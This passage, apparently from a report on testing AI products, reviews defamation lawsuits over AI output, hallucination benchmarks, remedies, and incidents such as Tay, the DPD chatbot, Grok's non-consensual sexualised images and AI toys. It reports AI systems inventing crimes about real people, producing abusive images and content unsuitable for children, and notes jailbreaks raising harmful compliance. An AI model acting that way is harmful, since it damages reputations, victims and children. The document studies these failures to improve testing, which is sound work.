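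Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. The federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline for moving it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). A defendant has 30 days to move a case after learning that more than $75,000 is at stake. A letter served with the complaint on 14 March put Wolf River's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, but Google did not move the case until 9 June. The judge did not consider whether the overview was defamatory.

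Volokh thinks this case is much stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. The company later raised its estimate of total damages to between $110 million and $210 million, which a court has yet to accept. A single cancelled contract may be more persuasive evidence. One customer allegedly withdrew from a $150,000 deal because of what Google showed, even after Wolf River's chief executive had said it was false. Unlike Riehl, who checked ChatGPT's claim and rejected it, this customer believed the search summary over the company, if the complaint is right.

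### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in the same Delaware court in October 2025. By his account, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into Gemini. Google's legal department received written complaints from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

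The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape and claims that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Claims Journal describes the case as being about Bard, but Google had dropped that name more than a year before these statements. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

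On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling does not decide whether Google defamed anyone. Adams also took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it could.

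Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him and to being deliberately biased against people with whom Google's executives disagree. Google objected that he was calling the AI a habitual source of falsehoods while asking the court to believe it on this point. The objection is a good one, since a chatbot can invent a user count just as it can invent a criminal record. Under the low standard, however, Adams let both allegations stand because she could not rule them out before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

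Adams's treatment of warnings is more useful to a company preparing a launch. Google argued that its warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person would rely on the output, and that they also counted against actual malice. Adams postponed ruling on this argument because she had no evidence of what the warning said at the time, how prominent it was, or whether and how Google showed it to people who asked about Starbuck. In *Walters*, discovery had answered such questions. A company that hopes to rely on a warning will therefore need proof, beyond its terms of use, of what appeared on the screen beside a particular answer on a particular date.

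Prior notice also matters. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false. Starbuck says he notified Google before any of the 22 statements appeared and that Google did nothing. Google replied that he had not shown what his letters said and that they had gone to its legal department, not its engineers. Adams accepted neither point as a reason for dismissal, because the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached people who could have acted on them. If discovery confirms this, Starbuck will have some evidence of actual malice. Volokh had made a similar point when the suit began.

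Adams was also unwilling to disregard the complaints about Bard, because Google had combined it with Gemini and the two might share a design. She did not decide how much weight the complaints deserve, but a company that launches a new version under a new name can't assume that a court will ignore complaints about the old one. An obvious spot test for a new version is to ask it about people who complained about the previous one. The people who write the tests can do this only if the legal department passes the complaints on to them.

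### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I decided case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026), in which a publishing house and its subsidiary sought an interim injunction against Google. In January, someone had searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. One of the sources it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publisher.

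German courts can order whoever directly causes an unlawful interference with someone's rights to stop it. The plaintiff does not have to prove fault, so the order can be made even against someone who took every care. The main question was therefore whether the overview was Google's own statement or only a display of other people's statements. If it was only a display, Google would have had to act only after learning of an obvious violation, as German courts had held for ordinary search results.

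The Munich court held that the AI Overview was Google's own statement, because it answered the question in its own words and structure and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges most stressed that the overview contained claims found on none of the linked pages. The publisher could hardly sue the owners of those pages for claims they had never made. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual.

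Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I rejected this defence because a statement does not become lawful just because a reader could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview could be understood on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

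A warning inside the overview would have removed one of the court's reasons, but it might not have changed the result, because the judges' main point was that Google had made a false statement of its own. In Georgia, the warnings helped to persuade the judge that the chatbot's output was not a statement of fact. The different facts help to reconcile the two decisions. The Georgia case concerned a sceptical expert in a long exchange with a chatbot, while the Google case concerned a summary at the top of a search page, where a passing reader may read only two lines.

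Because the factual claims were so damaging, the court also required Google to provide evidence that they were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The judges noted that neither Google nor its AI appeared to have checked the claims at all. They thought Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, without contacting their owners. A maker can make the same comparison before launch, although doing it well for millions of possible searches would be harder.

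The Munich case also involved prior notice. The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained and Google had still not compared the text with its sources.

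By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The court found this insufficient because Google had given no binding promise to stop and said it could not be certain that its algorithms would never produce the old claims again.

Two features of the judgment fall outside the MLCommons definition of defamation. The plaintiffs were companies, and the court classed the line about dubious practices as an opinion but banned it because it rested on false facts. German law normally protects opinions strongly, but the judges gave this one less weight because an algorithm produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction.

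The court refused to ban two of the statements the publisher had challenged. One was a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, which was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. An interim injunction awards no damages, though each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

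### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar defence two years earlier, in a case that was not about defamation. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay him the difference. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

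Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

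Moffatt's claim had a different legal basis from defamation because he was the user and had relied on the chatbot's answer himself. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it is a problem for any company that plans to blame its chatbot or its supplier's model. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a record of testing it against the airline's own fare rules would have been relevant evidence.

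### Test results as evidence

The rulings give companies a reason to keep records of their tests, but those records can also help a plaintiff. Suppose a tester asks a release candidate about the builder 20 times, and three replies include the invented prison sentence. The tester reports this, but a manager approves the launch without a fix. If the builder's lawyers obtained that report in discovery, they would have much stronger evidence of fault than Walters had.

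A general error rate poses less legal risk to the company. The Georgia judge did not think it negligent to publish while knowing that mistakes can happen, so a finding that some percentage of answers about people contain errors would probably not prove negligence by itself. A court might still ask how the company responded to the finding.

A company is unlikely to be legally safer if it avoids testing its product closely, though some lawyers may conclude otherwise. Ignorance did not help Google in the Munich case, because the publisher suing it did not have to prove fault. In the United States, a private plaintiff could argue that a reasonable publisher would have tested its product on questions about real people, and that the defendant did not. Walters lost on negligence partly because he never showed what a reasonable publisher would do. None of these courts has examined a launch test in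 detail, so it is still unclear how much testing would count as reasonable care.

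## Testing for false statements about real people

A test for false statements about real people has to account for how models produce such statements. The risk is greatest for people the model has very little information about.

### Why models invent facts about people

In training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Thousands of pages repeat that Paris is the capital of France, so the model has many chances to learn it. A builder may appear on only two pages, neither of which mentions a court. The model cannot infer whether he has a criminal record from general patterns in language or in the building trade. It can still produce a fluent sentence saying he went to prison for fraud, because its training data contained many similar sentences about other people.

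Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the research, trace the causes of hallucination from data collection to generating an answer. One cause that makers can control is scoring. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than answering "I don't know", however small p is. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would raise the average score only when p was greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, a guess would need a more than 75 per cent chance of being right.

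In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI criticises most scoreboards for ranking models by accuracy, because errors are worse than abstentions. It compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent of the questions right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors. More than half of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong.

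Models are more likely to give false answers when a question assumes something false, as when a neighbour who has heard gossip asks why a builder went to prison. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 terms and entities that do not exist. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7 per cent in some cases. Even leading models failed to abstain, especially when the question presumed that the thing was real. Jung and Gonen also show that invented terms can stand in for rare real ones, so their result is relevant to people who appear on only a few web pages.

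### What web search does not fix

A search product can look up facts that the model never learned, but the model still has to report them correctly. Alansari and Luqman define hallucination to include both false statements and statements that the outside evidence does not support. A summary of search results can contain either kind.

The product may retrieve a court report about another builder with the same name. It may find the right man but mistake his role, describing a witness at a trial, or the reporter who covered it, as the defendant. It may shorten "charged and acquitted" to "charged". The model may fill gaps in the retrieved pages with plausible details. If a newspaper got the story wrong, a faithful summary will repeat the error.

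A program can compare an answer with the pages it cites, as the Munich judges thought Google could have done. This should catch an accusation that appears on none of the pages. It will miss the newspaper's mistake, and it may also miss that the answer accuses the wrong builder, since the page does describe a conviction under that name.

### Two tests with one name

Testing a product for defamation can mean asking it to write a damaging lie about someone to see whether it refuses. It can also mean asking an honest question about someone to see whether the answer contains a damaging falsehood.

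The MLCommons benchmark tests whether a model will write smears on request. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected harmful text from leading models, including defamation, harassment and impersonation. Smears on request are worth testing for because a product that writes a convincing false news story about an ex-partner's arrest saves a malicious user a good deal of work.

A model can often detect a request for a smear from its wording and refuse it, but a neighbour's honest question about a builder contains no such wording to prompt a refusal.

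Most of the court cases are about answers to honest questions. Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit, Wolf River's customers were looking up a solar installer, and the person in the Munich case was checking whether a shop was a scam. Starbuck's complaints concern what chatbots told people about him. The class action over Grok's sexualised images looks like an exception, since people usually ask an image generator for the pictures it makes. A maker that tests only whether its product will write smears on request is therefore not testing for the kind of failure that has led to most of these lawsuits.

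### The Apertus test

Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the project team manually tested it with honest questions. Xu and colleagues describe the user as someone looking for information about a real person who receives an answer that is partly wrong and damaging. The team ran both parts of the test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

One part of the testing used a two-stage prompt that treated a made-up lawsuit as real. The model could either reject the false assumption or accept it and invent details.

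In the other part, testers asked about private individuals and looked for false biographies with enough correct detail to identify someone. A biography that is wrong in every detail may not harm anyone, because readers cannot connect it to a real person. If the model gets the builder's town and the name of his firm right, his neighbours are more likely to believe the rest.

The model rejected the imaginary lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian. The biography results varied widely between languages and names, but the model refused to write a biography in the vast majority of cases. When it did write one, it either added a disclaimer or produced something a reader could not reasonably link to a real person. Xu and colleagues mention Serbian as an exception only for the lawsuit.

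Serbian has a notable number of speakers in Switzerland. It has less training text than the other four languages and also uses a different alphabet. Because it was the only such language tested, the test cannot show whether the shortage of text or the alphabet caused the problem. The result was probably not due to chance, because something similar happened in the team's test of health advice. Testers again phrased their questions as if a harmful claim were true, and the model consistently warned them of the danger in every language except Serbian. A developer that has tested its chatbot only in English therefore has little reason to trust what the chatbot tells Serbian speakers about real people.

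The team decided not to block the release because the model did better than other commonly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This makes some sense, since people who could not get Apertus would probably download one of the others and, by the team's account, be worse off. But the comparison sets no minimum standard. A model that regularly invented lawsuits could pass if the other models invented more. The published account also does not name the other models or give their results.

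Xu and colleagues give no counts, so a "vast majority" could mean eight names out of ten or 950 out of 1,000. They do not state how many people the testers asked about, how they chose them, how many times they repeated each question, or how often the model accepted the lawsuit in Serbian. They also do not report results separately for the smaller and larger models. Repetition matters because a model that refuses once may answer the next time, as the audit of ChatGPT found.

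The team keeps the criteria for its manual tests private because they could help malicious users, and it offers its full review report on request. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep weapons tests secret but a weaker one here, because publishing the number of names and refusals would not help anyone smear a person.

Refusals were the main protection in the biography test, but the team did not run that test on the copies it had altered to remove refusals. A company that retrains the model would need to run the defamation test again.

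### HalluLens

The project also ran HalluLens, a public benchmark that separates errors about real subjects from descriptions of things that do not exist. For real subjects, it asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia. For the rest, it asks about entities that somebody has made up, some of them with names mixed from real ones, and the right response is to abstain. Xu and colleagues report these percentages for the two sizes of model:

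| Response | Smaller, v1.0 | Smaller, v1.5 | Larger, v1.0 | Larger, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: false answer | 71.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Short questions: correct answer | 18.8 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Short questions: refusal | 9.4 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Fabricated entities: abstention | 27.0 | 87.1 | 61.5 | 87.9 |
| Mixed entities: abstention | 18.5 | 38.2 | 15.7 | 29.0 |

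Version 1.5 is far better at declining to describe fabricated entities but no better on real ones, where the larger model has become slightly worse. Both models still get the mixed names wrong most of the time, perhaps because the names look familiar.

This suggests that the manual test could miss the people most at risk if it uses only private persons. Those most at risk may be local councillors, company directors and minor athletes, who appear in enough text for the model to attempt an answer but not enough for it to get the facts right.

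HalluLens covers all kinds of subjects, and most of the errors it finds, such as a wrong date for a bridge, would not damage anyone's reputation. The project used a different evaluator model from the original benchmark, so outsiders cannot compare its scores with the official ones. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because a check with another evaluator changed the rates by at most two points.

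### What laboratories report about errors

In 2025 OpenAI was testing its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with answers based on publicly available facts. It published the results in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. According to the technology site Techzine, GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19 per cent on PersonQA in February 2025. The later o3 made more claims overall, which produced both more correct statements and more false ones, and OpenAI did not know why.

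These figures are now mainly of historical interest. PersonQA was also a limited guide to defamation, because testers could only write questions about people with a public record. A perfect score would have revealed little about what the model would say about the builder.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe a different approach to testing for hallucinations. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, removed identifying details, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. Each was also significantly less likely than its predecessor to repeat a reported error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, so it expects much lower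 error rates in ordinary use.

Retesting for reported errors is useful, since Starbuck's case against Google depends on statements that allegedly appeared after he had complained. But it can find only errors that a user noticed. A neighbour who believes that the builder went to prison has no reason to report the answer, and the builder never saw it. Neither card's hallucination section gives a separate figure for errors about people, so a reader cannot tell whether the improvement extends to those errors.

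OpenAI also replayed past conversations using GPT-5.6 and had another model label its replies. OpenAI concluded that fabricated facts were very rare overall, but warned that the labels for this category were less precise.

An earlier OpenAI chart shows average hallucination rates between 0.6 and 5.7 per cent for five models, including GPT-5 versions, on three tests with web browsing switched on. One of the tests, FActScore, has a model write biographies and then checks the individual claims in them. A low error rate per claim can still produce a much higher rate per biography. If a biography contains 30 claims and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent. Most of those errors would be harmless, but readers have little reason to doubt a false claim when the rest of the biography is correct.

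*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's tests of whether the model resists false premises and gives in under pressure. The model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. These results are encouraging, but a model that corrects a false premise about chemistry may still accept one about a stranger's criminal record.

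### Remedies and their costs

A tester who finds false statements about people can recommend that the product refuse to discuss private individuals. This would protect the builder from an invented conviction, but it would also hide his good reviews from the neighbour and stop a tenant from checking whether a landlord has a licence. It is hard to decide whether people such as councillors and local business owners count as private. The rule would not have helped Wolf River or the Munich publisher, because both are companies. The wording of a refusal can also do harm. For example, "I can't discuss the allegations against him" implies that there are some.

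A milder option is to let the product discuss anyone but instruct it to admit when it lacks information. *Apertus* (2025), the report on version 1.0, lists several system prompts of this kind, including one with an instruction never to make up new facts. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it works only to the extent that the model can distinguish what it knows from what it is guessing. Training a model to abstain may be more effective. The user loses some correct answers, though perhaps not many. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, the model that abstained on about half the questions was only two points less accurate than the other, although the models also differed in other ways.

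Makers with access to a model's internals can also try to detect made-up statements as the model produces them. Researchers working on the smaller Apertus model built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether it is hallucinating. Xu and colleagues report that, after some repairs, the probe reached an AUC of 0.90, which means it would rate a hallucinated example as more suspicious than a sound one 90 per cent of the time. A product could use such a score to hold back doubtful sentences, but if most of its sentences are true, a filter strict enough to catch nearly every made-up one would probably hold back many correct ones too.

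When a product cites sources, users can still ask about anyone, but they have to check the claims themselves. Citations can also make a false statement look better supported than it is, as they allegedly did in the overview about Wolf River. They are more useful if the maker also checks that each cited page supports the sentence attached to it, and deletes the sentences that fail. This check makes answers slower and may remove some correct statements that draw on several pages.

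The narrowest remedy is to block the person's name. After a complaint, the developer adds the name to a list, and a filter stops any reply that contains it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT's replies broke off when they were about to include the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

A filter that blocks the name "David Mayer" blocks statements about everyone called David Mayer. It also blocks true statements about the person who complained, which is a serious loss if he is a politician or a surgeon. Yet it can miss a misspelling of the name, or a description such as "the man who owns the roofing firm on Mill Lane". If the filter stops the whole reply, anyone can prevent the product from summarising a web page by putting a blocked name on it.

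Blocking also protects only people who have found a false statement about themselves and managed to complain. It makes most sense as a stopgap, when a maker knows its product is repeating a particular falsehood and engineers need time to find the cause.

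## Testing for offensive output

Whether a reply is offensive depends on the product, whereas a claim that a builder went to prison is true or false even if a tester cannot always find out which. A joke that suits an adult comedy app may be wrong for a shop's chatbot and much worse from a talking teddy bear. A maker therefore has to write down what its product must not say before anyone can test for it.

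### From a policy to a report

Google's workflow for adversarial testing begins with a policy on forbidden output. Google expects every generative AI product to have written rules about such output and a safeguard to enforce each rule. The team then tests for failure modes, which are the ways the product could break the rules.

A shop can easily write a policy that bans slurs, but it also has to decide whether its chatbot may swear at a customer who swore first, joke about the shop, or repeat a slur when summarising a customer's complaint about a driver. The MLCommons rule on hate would not settle the first two of these questions.

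Next, the team builds a set of test queries, which Google divides into two kinds. Explicitly adversarial queries contain abusive language, express a forbidden opinion or try to trick the model. Implicitly adversarial queries look innocent but touch on a sensitive subject such as religion, health or money. For example, a customer might ask the shop to avoid Saturday deliveries because she keeps the Sabbath, and the reply could include a stereotype about Jews.

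Google advises testers to include creative phrasing and innocent-looking queries, because safety filters are likely to catch highly toxic language. A test set full of slurs may show only that the filter recognises slurs. Google also recommends varying the queries in length, vocabulary, topic and form. Like the company in Ofcom's example, a team can write a few dozen queries per category by hand and use software to vary them, but the variations will probably miss whatever the original writers overlooked. Google recommends leaving out examples that fit several labels, such as both hate speech and obscenity, because automated systems may mishandle them. This makes labelling easier, but much real abuse is both hateful and obscene.

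The team then runs the queries through the product and labels the replies. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can do most of this work. Google warns that classifiers may be inaccurate on loosely defined categories such as hate speech, and wants people to check the labels about which the classifier is unsure. That check misses any reply the classifier confidently mislabels, which is a good reason to follow Google's other suggestion and have people label a sample of the replies too. (Evaluator models, which can replace simpler classifiers, have reliability problems of their own.)

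Finally, the team reports its results to the engineers and to whoever decides on the launch. Google asks for examples of the worst failures as well as overall rates. The examples matter because a rate may count a mildly rude remark and a racial slur as one violation each.

### Ordinary users and attackers

Microsoft's red team has good reason to consider an unprovoked offensive reply worse than a provoked one. The unprovoked reply offends someone who didn't seek it, such as a customer asking about a parcel, rather than someone who spent an hour trying to get a slur out of the chatbot. Customers also far outnumber attackers, and if a harmless question produces an insult once, other customers will probably get insults too.

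The Apertus project's results show how much the kind of user can matter. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller Apertus 1.5 model on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The model complied with 1.3 per cent of direct requests, but with 31.5 per cent when testers used jailbreaks written by people. The combined figure of 26.5 per cent describes neither result well. Xu and colleagues treat the benchmark as a proxy for safety in non-adversarial use, but a person who asks directly for something harmful is hardly an ordinary customer. Neither figure measures how the model would answer an ordinary customer such as the woman who keeps the Sabbath.

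Ranking accidents above attacks makes sense when the user is the person harmed, but not when a user asks for a degrading picture of a classmate, because the harm then falls on the classmate.

### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot for playful conversation, on Twitter in March 2016. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Tay was soon denying the Holocaust and insulting a female game developer. Part of the problem was that Tay repeated users' statements to keep them talking. Microsoft had apparently not even filtered out racist labels or common swear words.

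Azeem Azhar, an AI expert, said that Microsoft could have blocked certain terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people moderate Tay for the first few days. To test whether such safeguards were needed, Microsoft could have sent Tay hateful messages and checked whether it repeated them. This judgement is made with hindsight, but a year earlier the media company Gawker had used a Coca-Cola bot that repeated fans' messages to post passages from *Mein Kampf*. Ingram was writing the day after Tay's offensive posts and does not describe what Microsoft had tested.

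Meta released BlenderBot 3 as a public demonstration in August 2022. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) quotes Meta's statement that it had conducted large-scale studies, co-organised workshops and developed new safeguards before the release. Meta also warned that the chatbot could still make "rude or offensive comments". Within days, BlenderBot 3 was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election.

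Asking innocent-looking questions about Jews and elections many times each would probably have exposed both problems. Meta may well have done this, since its warning describes the result, but it released the demonstration anyway. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, called the replies painful but argued that public demonstrations were needed to build better systems, and Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Meyer finds this fair for a demonstration, but adds that few people would want a company to fully launch such a chatbot.

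### DPD's swearing chatbot

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the parcel company DPD's chatbot to find his parcel or connect him with a person. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about its failings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot complied, called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and swore when he asked it to. DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

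The chatbot had told Beauchamp that it was not allowed to swear, so it apparently had an instruction against swearing, which did not work. DPD's brief statement does not mention any test of the update. If its explanation is right, the obvious check would have been to run the old test queries on the updated version. Those queries would need to include things an annoyed customer is likely to try, such as asking the chatbot to swear or mock the company. This is an inference from the conversation, as DPD has not explained what the error was.

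A general-purpose test might have missed the poem because it contains no slur, threat or sexual content, and insulting a delivery company breaks none of the MLCommons rules. The poem would have failed only under a policy written for DPD. It mostly harmed DPD, since Beauchamp said he had enjoyed an "entertaining 10 minutes".

### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal with antisemitic posts in July 2025. Around the following New Year, it was making images of real people in bikinis or otherwise stripped down without their consent. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that some of these people were children and that Musk promoted the trend.

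Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as the greater of £18 million and 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. X responded by pointing to a statement warning of consequences for users who prompted Grok to make illegal content. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women in June, months after xAI had promised to improve. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. It was still issuing updates on the Grok investigation in October.

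In the United States, a group of women have brought a proposed class action against xAI. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the women may remain anonymous because a judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI uses abusive images generated by Grok to train it further. If so, failures in one version could make the next one worse.

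xAI has meanwhile sued a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes its claim that a man in South Carolina used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The company may have a good case against him, but his guilt would not show that xAI had taken enough care.

In November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The attorneys general allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

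Testers could probably have exposed the problem by uploading an ordinary photograph of a consenting adult colleague and asking for a version with fewer clothes. If Grok had complied, testers following Thorn's advice would have assumed that children were at risk too, without running an illegal test.

If the states are right about the spicy mode, though, xAI would have learned little from the check, because the company had already decided to offer nudity. The failure would then lie in the policy, which needed to distinguish invented adults from real people who had not agreed to appear. The lawsuits may reveal what xAI tested and what it knew.

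### A plush cat for three-year-olds

Advertising for the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a talking plush cat, offered "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" to children as young as three. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that when NBC News tested the cat in November 2026, it described a Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in graphic detail and defined gang rape. Tangermann first called the cat eager to discuss atrocities, but wrote in a later article that testers could easily coax it into doing so. A small child is less likely to hear such things if the toy has to be coaxed, but either description is damning for a toy sold as safe.

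Tangermann does not report what Contixo had tested. In one ordinary check, an adult plays a child who has overheard something about a war and keeps asking questions. Nobody has shown that this would have caught the problem, but it is close to what the journalists did. A policy for three-year-olds could also be much stricter than one for adults and limit the toy to a short list of subjects.

An adult testing an AI toy for offensive output would need to talk to it for some time. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report. Two, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the panda gave a ten-point list of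 places to look for knives. A test that started a new conversation for every question would have made these toys look safer than they were.

PIRG found that a teddy bear called Kumma talked about knives, matches and sex (Walker, *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*). OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended the bear's developer (CNN, 2025). The case was a public warning to toy makers, and anyone launching a talking toy afterwards could at least test it on those three subjects. In January 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media published a wider test, in which 27 per cent of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children (Education Week, *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'*, 2026).

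The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, said in NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that toys from responsible companies must meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests. That figure offers little reassurance without knowing how many of the tests involve conversation with the toy. Miko, which makes a robot for children aged five to ten, said its product does better than leading general-purpose models on its own child-safety benchmarks. This comparison is weak evidence of safety, since those models were not designed for five-year-olds. PIRG's report is better evidence for Miko, which says the report found its safeguards the most consistent.

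Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove Pixie-Paw from their online stores after NBC contacted them. Walmart had been selling the toy, although it says it has controls to block AI toys that fail its certification requirements. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon has since removed many AI toys, including Contixo's, and requires brands to get approval before selling them. California and New York have banned the sale of certain toys containing chatbots for four and five years respectively, starting in early 2027.

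### What toxicity benchmarks measure

Pixie-Paw's answers might have done well on a standard toxicity benchmark, because these benchmarks mostly test for text that abuses or demeans people, regardless of who the reader is. Its account of the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar contained no insults and would have been useful to a history student.

RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the beginning of a passage from the web and has a classifier or evaluator model judge the continuation. PolyGloToxicityPrompts does the same in many languages. ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without using a slur. Testers usually ask the model to tell the hateful statements from the harmless ones, so a good score shows that it can recognise hate but not that it never produces it. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes,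 for example when a story does not reveal which of two people committed a theft.

The Apertus project ran all four benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report these percentages:

| Benchmark | Better score | Smaller, v1.0 | Smaller, v1.5 | Larger, v1.0 | Larger, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Higher | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 |
| ToxiGen | Higher | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Lower | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
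| PolyGloToxicityPrompts | Lower | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the gains on BBQ and ToxiGen, and describe the toxicity of the continuations as low throughout. It is low in English, but it rose in both sizes of model, and on the multilingual benchmark it rose by well over half. The team consulted BBQ and ToxiGen while adjusting the models' training, and kept the two continuation benchmarks aside as an independent check. The difference between the two pairs of results may be partly coincidence, since the models also became somewhat better at resisting the requests in HarmBench, another benchmark kept aside. Still, a maker that reports only the benchmarks it trained towards will probably give too favourable a picture.

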